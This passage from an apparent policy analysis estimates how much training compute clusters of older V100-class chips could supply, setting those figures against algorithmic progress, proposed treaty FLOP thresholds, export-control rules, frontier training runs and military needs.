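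dies per wafer ≈ π × (diameter/2)² ÷ die area − π × diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)

For the V100, this gives 87 − 23, or about 63 after rounding down. The number of working chips also depends on yield. The table gives the approximate number of wafers needed for each cluster size.

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 1,000 chips | For 10,000 chips | For 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
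| 80% | 50 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 32 | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 13 | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 3 | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 2% | 1 | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Yield can therefore change the number of wafers needed by a factor of 40. A production line that starts 10,000 wafers a month processes about 330 a day. One day's wafers could supply the processors for a 10,000-chip cluster at 50% yield, but at 2% the cluster would need more than three weeks' worth. The lowest yields are unlikely to last, because a builder can add spare parts or switch to smaller dies.

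By the same method, the simple calculation shows that training DeepSeek-V3 in 100 days would take 9,900 to 15,500 V100-class chips, or 310 to 490 wafers at 50% yield. Including the extra arithmetic, later training stages and 90% availability would raise the range to about 410 to 640 wafers.

An inspector who does not know the yield can still set an upper limit on the number of working chips, because a thousand wafers can hold at most 63,000 complete V100-sized dies. A yield estimate lowers that number. Test records from the same factory and design are a safer basis for the estimate than another company's experience.

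The DF1000's lead over the V100 in the table of cases may come only from using more silicon. Its peak throughput suggests that each DF1000 might contain four V100-sized processor dies. If so, 10,000 DF1000s would need 40,000 working dies, or about 1,300 processor wafers at 50% yield, before any losses in stacking.

Stacked chips also need memory wafers. Reports of a three-layer structure suggest that each processor has two layers of memory. If so, the same 10,000 DF1000s would need about 2,600 memory wafers if the factory bonds whole wafers together. 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026) reports that the DF1000's wafer production, packaging and testing all use Chinese suppliers. An inspector could therefore compare those suppliers' processor wafers, memory wafers and bonding records, and whichever accounted for the fewest chips would limit the number of finished chips.

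## What the same compute buys with today's training methods

Training a language model today with the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3 would produce a much better model than GPT-3. Developers now train on far more text, choose it more carefully, and, after pretraining, teach models to reason through problems. These changes reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. Analysts who have estimated a cluster's FLOP should therefore use recent models to judge what the cluster could produce.

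### Recent models at GPT-3's compute

The table compares GPT-3 with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and two sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives those for the larger Olmo 3. The FLOP figures for the recent models follow from the six-operation rule.

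| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 180 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 |

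At the speed OpenAI measured for GPT-3, 1,000 V100-class chips could train Olmo 3 7B in about 120 days. Olmo 3 32B took as much compute as 10,000 V100-class chips would deliver in 100 days under the cautious estimate. Its developers pretrained it on 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35 days, which works out to 300 TFLOP/s per chip, or 30% of peak. The table excludes training after pretraining, which took about nine of the 56 days needed for the first reasoning version.

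The best-known test with scores for both GPT-3 and Olmo is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ettinger and colleagues report 86.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a reasoning model built on Olmo 3 32B.

Compute explains only a small part of that gap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If the same held for MMLU, 3.5 times as much compute would raise a score of 44% to about 55%.

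Olmo 3.1 Think wrote out its reasoning before answering the test questions, and GPT-3 did not. But the earlier Olmo 2 Instruct 32B, a non-reasoning model, scored 77.1%, so reasoning explains less than half of the difference between Olmo 3.1 Think and GPT-3.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025 that used about as much training compute and did substantially better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that this implies compute efficiency improved by a factor of two to five a year, which compounds to between 40 and 4,000 over the five years between the models. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the outputs of stronger models, whose compute would not be included in the comparison.

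### Where the improvement came from

GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it trained on. OpenAI designed it when the best available scaling law, from Kaplan and colleagues, favoured large models and relatively little data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla itself used 20 tokens per parameter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The saving is larger for bigger runs.

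The recent models in the table were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which uses more training compute than necessary but produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A smaller model is also easier to train on old chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, Olmo 3 7B's parameters and optimizer data take up 112 GB and need four of the larger V100s, while GPT-3's would need 88 of them. Engineers would have much less work splitting the smaller model across chips and would probably get more speed out of each chip.

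Better data may have contributed even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while changes to the model and its training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

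The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later ones draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select the most useful pages. But GPT-3's run was more than 30,000 times as large as these experiments, and Patel and Han think careful selection matters less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many changes to model design save little compute in small tests but make very large runs possible.

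Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Llama 2 (2023) probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3. Developers have removed training data that nobody tests for and added data close to what the tests cover. That makes models more useful, but part of the measured progress comes from models learning different things rather than learning more per operation.

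Mixture-of-experts designs save roughly another factor of two, according to the literature estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. They save arithmetic but not memory.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining has become much more important since GPT-3. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematics exercises with known answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. But GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

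The gains are uneven. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 4.6% for the same-sized Olmo 2 Instruct. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, it scored lower than the older model, 30.9% to 37.2%. The two models also had different pretraining data, so reinforcement learning does not explain the whole change, but extrapolating from the mathematics score would overestimate the newer model's general knowledge.

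Reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does, because the chips have to generate all those attempts. It therefore suits chips with stacked memory, such as the DF1000. A cluster with conventional memory would be at a greater disadvantage in reinforcement learning than its pretraining speed suggests.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and used 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Many developers now do something similar by training on synthetic text, which AI models write. Olmo 3's training data included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces.

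Multiplying these factors would overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues measured the individual effects of several changes between an older type of model and a modern one. The product of those effects was 21.7, but the changes together reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9.

### What an isolated builder would have

A builder cut off from foreign companies and their newest models would still have everything published before then, including the Chinchilla rule, mixture-of-experts designs, the main methods for reinforcement learning, and large public collections of text. Ettinger and colleagues released their training data, code and intermediate models, so a capable team could follow the whole process and adapt it to its own chips.

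Mertens and colleagues tried to separate this shared knowledge from what individual developers know. They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and related each model's MMLU-Pro score to its compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Differences between developers were larger. The most efficient developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did.

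Microsoft had that highest figure, and its Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data. Part of what looks like secret knowledge may therefore be access to stronger models to generate such data. DeepSeek, which had much less compute than the American leaders, was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers by the same measure.

Even within a single company, after allowing for release date and compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects specialization, but a new builder is unlikely to match the best published model of a given size at the first attempt. Apertus, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on a Swiss supercomputer, has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3.1 Think, but its instruction-following version scored 70.2% on MMLU and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME.

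An isolated builder could distill from any open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) that it had already copied. Training would then take much less compute, but the builder would already have that model's abilities without training anything. Distillation works well for making a smaller or more specialized version of a known model, but it helps much less in surpassing the best model available. To surpass it, a builder would have to rely on its own compute, data and reinforcement learning.

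### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express progress in training methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If old methods need compute C to reach some result and new methods need C/f, the gain is f. Estimates of how fast f grows differ widely.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was the standard one for some time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Epoch fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four in 2025, and that a study of falling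 prices for AI use estimated about three.

The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Critics have since shown that this assumption could make progress look much faster or slower than it was, because developers with better methods may also use more compute.

Later studies that use capability tests give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated sixfold progress a year within families of related models. It excluded models distilled from stronger ones, so distillation cannot easily explain that rate. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher identified the models that reached each capability level with the least compute to date and fitted a trend line for each level. The median trend is 16-fold a year, and an average using subjective weights is 60-fold.

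This second approach depends on very few models. In one case that Epoch AI describes, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
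| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold, calculated from their totals |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on 809 models, shared progress only | About 3.5-fold, calculated from their total |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Comparison within model families | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
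| Scher | Least compute for each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Author's best guess, including training after pretraining | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The experiments give the lowest rates partly because they leave out reinforcement learning and most distillation. The highest rates measure how quickly developers match a level someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

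### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a more basic problem with using any single rate, because some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and almost all later language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other changes saved about the same proportion at every size they tested.

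For small runs, the experiments could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain was 3,360-fold, made up of factors of 352 from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 from everything else. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and the exact figures could easily be wrong.

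GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so it already had by far the largest gain of the period. On these figures, the improvements it lacked reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of about ten, before counting better data and reinforcement learning. Applying the average rate of improvement for 2012 to 2023 to a 2020 model such as GPT-3 therefore counts the Transformer's gain twice.

A cluster that can deliver 10²⁴ FLOP is large enough to benefit from the known scale-dependent methods. Its owner would have more trouble finding new ones, because an improvement that appears only at 10²⁵ FLOP would look useless in every test the cluster could run.

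A builder with a fixed supply of chips may also progress more slowly than the leading companies' figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. This year's model usually used more compute, which makes scale-dependent methods look better. In an invented example, the gain is about 3.3 by this calculation and 2.5 if compute stays constant. Davidson expects the difference to be modest over a single year, but a builder who never gets more chips would lose it every year.

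### OpenAI's faster progress in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss, measured on text from OpenAI's own code, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

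Algorithmic progress did not necessarily become seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two causes. The earlier rate was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

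gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. This would explain a sudden jump without any lasting change in the speed of research. Still, nine months at the new rate would reduce loss by about 0.12, more than the whole reduction from 2022 to early 2026, so stored-up research would have to account for a great deal.

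There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI used a small amount of test text, and some critics wonder whether a change in how its models divide text into tokens affected the results. Broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warns that pretraining loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

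Outsiders probably could not copy these gains quickly. A loss curve shows that a company has improved but not how, and the gains that came from larger runs require more chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. An isolated builder with V100-class chips could use only the gains that came from better methods, and only after someone published or leaked those methods.

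Such methods tend to spread. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, not far behind Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. Ivanov also compared 19 of these models at equal pretraining loss and found that they still improved by 6.9 points a year, about half the open-weight rate. So a builder could make substantial progress through reinforcement learning and other later stages even if its pretraining did not improve. But most of these models' developers had modern chips and could learn from one another's models, and an isolated builder would have neither advantage.

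### Converting GPT-3's compute into present terms

An analyst who has only a FLOP count from 2020 can convert it with an assumed annual rate:

present equivalent = FLOP in 2020 ÷ (annual gain)^(years)

OpenAI described GPT-3 six and a half years ago. The table shows how much compute would match it today if training efficiency had risen twofold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, or tenfold, its best guess. It also shows how much compute a developer using 2020 methods would have needed to match a model trained today with GPT-3's compute.

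| Annual gain | Total gain over 6.5 years | FLOP to match GPT-3 now | Time on V100s at GPT-3's speed | What GPT-3's budget is worth in 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 91 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1,630 chip-days | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 1,260 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 117 chip-days | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10-fold | 3.2 million | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 67 minutes on one chip | 9.9 × 10²⁹ |

The low and high results differ by a factor of 35,000, and the high one is not believable. The compute in the last row would train a 10-million-parameter model on 1.7 billion tokens, and a model that small could hold only a fraction of GPT-3's knowledge. Tenfold a year may be a fair estimate of recent progress towards new capabilities, but progress at GPT-3's level of performance can't have been that fast in every year since 2020. The result for twofold yearly progress is more plausible and is close to the 44-fold total that Patel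 and Han's two factors imply for 2019 to 2025.

Comparing a cluster with a recent model avoids most of this uncertainty. Ten thousand V100-class chips could deliver 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That range includes the compute used to train Olmo 3 32B and nearly reaches the amount used for DeepSeek-V3. Olmo 3 is about a year old, so the comparison has to account for only one year of progress. If the compute needed to match a model falls two- to tenfold a year, matching Olmo 3 32B would now take between 1.1 × 10²³ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fivefold range.

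## Comparing the estimate with limits, frontier runs and military needs

In 100 days, 10,000 V100-class chips could deliver 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some proposed treaties would ban training runs of about that size, but OpenAI reportedly used more than 300 times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. How much this amount of compute matters militarily depends on the task and on what an opponent has.

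### Limits in law and in proposed treaties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not ban such models, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

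Treaty proposals mostly set lower limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists four: 10²¹ FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has made a more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with three thresholds. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need inspectors' approval and could use only listed methods. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed when the treaty took effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures.

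The table shows how many V100-class chips would reach each threshold in 100 days. The first range is based on the speeds from GPT-3 and Summit, with the chips running nonstop. The cautious estimate uses 18 TFLOP/s per chip and 70% availability.

| FLOP | Role in law or proposals | Chips at GPT-3 to Summit speed | Chips, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's limit | 3 to 5 | 9 |
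| 10²² | Monitoring begins in MIRI's draft | 30 to 47 | 92 |
| 10²³ | MIRI's limit on further training of old models; Bilge's limit; EU sign of a general-purpose model | 300 to 470 | 920 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ban; Trager and colleagues' limit | 3,000 to 4,700 | 9,200 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk; PauseAI's limit | 30,000 to 47,000 | 92,000 |

At 50% yield, the 3,000 to 4,700 chips for 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 95 to 150 wafers. A production line with a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month starts that many in less than half a day. Reaching the EU threshold would be a much bigger undertaking, and nobody appears to have run a long training job on 30,000 chips of this class.

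Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, and they wanted a margin for better methods. They concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their draft would have allowed GPT-3 and Gopher, with monitoring, but not DeepSeek-V3, which 10,000 V100-class chips could train in five to eight months.

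The draft counts the operations a training run performs, presumably including recomputation. V100-class chips often need full recomputation, and a run that uses it would reach the limit after 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP of useful arithmetic. Inspectors and builders would therefore need to agree on which count to use.

### How the rules treat older chips

The US export-control test of October 2023 applies to each chip separately. It multiplies peak throughput in TFLOP/s by the number format's bit length, so the V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000, below the main limit of 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips with a high score per square millimetre, but the V100 is below those too.

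MIRI's draft instead limits the total capacity of a cluster, and it covers AI chips made on 28nm or finer processes. A cluster must be in a monitored facility if its peak throughput or memory exceeds that of 16 NVIDIA H100s. Sixteen H100s have a 16-bit peak of 15,824 TFLOP/s, equal to about 127 V100s, but their 1,280 GB of memory equals that of only 40 of the 32 GB V100s. A cluster of these V100s would therefore exceed the memory limit first, at 41 chips.

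This rule restricts old chips more tightly than new ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Forty V100s, each running at the speed achieved in GPT-3's training, would need about four months to reach 10²² FLOP and 32 years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft's plan for monitoring chip production fits mature nodes less well. Scher and colleagues expect it to be feasible because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced logic chips, HBM and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A 14nm factory doesn't need extreme ultraviolet machines, and chips such as Sunway's and the DF1000 don't use HBM. Scher and colleagues also suggest identifying AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix units, but a chip with stacked DRAM instead of HBM could be identified only by its matrix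 units. The draft does require factories to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track production, and this rule would cover a 14nm line if inspectors knew what it was making.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Its own analysis covers only AI accelerators and excludes legacy and general-purpose chips without built-in security. The V100 doesn't fit neatly into either group because it is an AI accelerator but predates many of the security features that newer proposals rely on. Inspectors could still use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these external methods can cover every case.

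They also found that detection becomes harder as thresholds fall. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and 10,000 V100s would need only 3.6 to 5.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today but that secretly making simpler ones could become feasible. Even then, they expect a factory to be easier to find than the data centres it supplies. Wafer records would therefore matter more for old chips than for new ones.

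### The frontier in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra's training run appears to be the largest with a public estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for Astra. Parekh calls this a 50-million-fold increase, which implies about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra.

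The number of chips makes that estimate plausible. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack those would hold 7.2 million GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs ran for 100 days, each would have needed to sustain about 1,040 TFLOP/s to reach the estimate, a little under half the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's current chips. This is only a rough check because OpenAI has not published the length of the run.

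Astra therefore used 300 to 900 times as much compute as 10,000 V100-class chips could deliver in 100 days. At GPT-3's speed, the ratio is about 420, and the cluster would need 116 years to match Astra. Ten thousand chips that had the DF1000's advertised peak and ran at 30% utilization would need 18 years.

According to Epoch AI, the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a cluster that is behind by a factor of 420 today will be behind by a factor of 2,100 in a year.

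Older chips use much more electricity for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million. The same compute on V100s would take about 2,050 gigawatt-hours, almost seven times as much, if each operation used as much energy as it did in GPT-3's training.

The largest data centres have hundreds of times the computing capacity of the example cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site's capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, while the example cluster's 10,000 V100s are equal to about 1,260. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 has not grown since August, that is roughly 60 times the capacity of the example cluster.

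### What military systems need

Governments rarely publish the training compute of military systems. The Congressional Research Service says US chip controls are partly meant to keep China from applying commercial AI and chip advances to military uses, but it gives no compute figure for any weapon or intelligence system. For most military uses, analysts have to estimate compute from similar civilian models.

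Image recognition models need very little compute to train. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and does not appear to have published how much compute its models took. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of that period, took 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one V100 could perform in 32 hours at the speed V100s reached in training GPT-3. A system that took 1,000 times as much would need 13 V100s for 100 days and would still be below MIRI's monitoring threshold. The harder part is probably collecting and labelling enough images of military targets, taken from realistic angles and in bad weather.

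Language models for intelligence analysts need more compute, but mature-node chips can still supply it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a model for military questions, from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Meta trained its first two models of that size on one and two trillion tokens, so the base model took between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than GPT-3 took, and 370 to 730 V100-class chips could supply it in 100 days at the per-chip speed of GPT-3's training run. The ChatBIT researchers didn't have to train the base model themselves, because Meta had already released it. It isn't clear whether the Chinese military ever used ChatBIT.

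The training compute needed for cyber operations is unknown. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic has not published Claude's training compute. A weaker model might have been enough for some of the attacks, but the case does not show how much weaker.

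Some military computing is not AI training. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on its restricted list in 2015 for supporting supercomputing programmes linked to nuclear activities. Nuclear simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, so a limit on AI training would not restrict them.

A military also needs chips to run its models. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations for each token it processes, two for each active parameter. Running at 10% of their peak speed, 10,000 V100s could process 1.7 million tokens a second, enough for 34,000 simultaneous users at 50 tokens a second each. So a cluster that takes months to train one good model could then run it for a large intelligence service.

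### Two readings of the same numbers

One reading is that governments have to watch mature-node production because old chips were good enough to train GPT-3 and training methods have since improved greatly. Ten thousand V100-class chips could now train something like DeepSeek-V3. Many harmful uses depend on what a model can do, regardless of how good other countries' models are. A government can search intercepted messages or identify dissidents just as well even if a foreign company has a much better model. Many hospitals and small firms will also remain badly defended against cyberattacks.

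The case for this reading also gets stronger over time if research continues. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Forty V100s could then train it in about four months, and a cluster of that size would be unmonitored under their draft. This is why they also want to restrict research on training methods.

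Ten thousand chips is a small fraction of what a factory could make. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 320,000 V100-class processors a month at 50% yield. Matching Astra's compute in 100 days would take 2.7 to 4.2 million of them, or roughly nine to thirteen months of production. By processor count alone, a frontier run is within reach of a country with one medium-sized 14nm line.

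In practice, obtaining the processors would be easier than supplying them with power and memory and getting them to work together. At 330 watts each, they would draw 0.9 to 1.4 gigawatts, which is about as much as all the computing equipment at Colossus 2, or more. Epoch AI estimates that China will have enough HBM in 2026 for only about 720,000 chips with 32 GB each, the amount in a V100. No one has shown that millions of such chips can work on one training job, and the largest demonstration used 96,000. A project on this scale would also be impossible to miss, so inspectors would have months to object.

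The other reading is that military advantage is relative and the frontier has moved too far for old chips to matter. An army gains little from a model trained with hundreds of times less compute than its opponent's. This is clearest when AI systems compete directly. If the defender's model finds and fixes software flaws before the attacker's model finds them, it matters little how capable the attacker's model is in absolute terms. The same could be true of electronic warfare or fast planning, where each side responds to the other.

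Better training methods do not help the weaker side catch up if both sides have them. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report that US companies control about 80% of the computing power behind AI, and that Google probably owns four times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies combined. China may be the most capable potential builder with a 14nm line, but it also has better chips of its own, so using scarce engineers and electricity on V100-class chips could leave it further behind.

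Both sides can accept the FLOP estimates. They disagree partly about which uses matter. Some tasks, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, depend mostly on absolute capability, while others, such as breaking into a well-defended network, depend mostly on relative capability. They also disagree about whether the frontier will keep moving, which is harder to resolve.

Without an agreement, the relative reading is more convincing for competition between major powers, because the leaders' compute is growing fivefold a year and a fixed stock of old chips falls behind at nearly that rate. The absolute reading still applies to repression and to attacks on weak targets, but advanced chips and existing models already make both possible, so monitoring only mature-node factories would do little to prevent them.

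An agreement that froze the frontier would make old chips much more important. If the compute needed to match the frontier fell threefold a year, a secret project could close a 420-fold gap in about five and a half years with 10,000 V100-class chips, or in about three and a half with 100,000. A small, isolated team would probably improve its methods more slowly, but even slow progress would eventually close the gap if the frontier stayed frozen.

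Treaty members would still have the better models for some years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them keep using existing AI in monitored data centres, so a violator with a new 10²⁴-FLOP model would face governments that still had Astra. But the draft also requires members to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If many chips were switched off, a hidden cluster could become valuable immediately, even without better methods.

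How much cheating a treaty can tolerate also depends on its purpose. A treaty to preserve the military balance could tolerate a cheater who remained far behind. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so a secret project would be a serious violation even if it gave its owner no military advantage. Such a treaty would require monitoring mature-node factories from the start, because chips made in the first year could still be used to train models in the fifth.

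### Why train in secret when models are free?

Anyone can download open-weight models that took more compute to train than this cluster could deliver in 100 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At the per-chip speed of GPT-3's training run, 10,000 V100s would need six to eight months to match these totals, and the resulting model would probably be worse because a new team would make more mistakes. ChatBIT's developers started from an open-weight model instead of training their own from scratch.

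Even the recipe for a model of this size is becoming public. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. By the six-operation rule, training it takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the range for 10,000 V100-class chips. The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and planned to finish pretraining on 1 December. A government that only wants a model like this has little reason to build a secret cluster to pretrain one.

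Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that a treaty could not feasibly stop people from using weights already released. They count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open. Their 10²³ FLOP limit on further training is meant to prevent large changes to these models.

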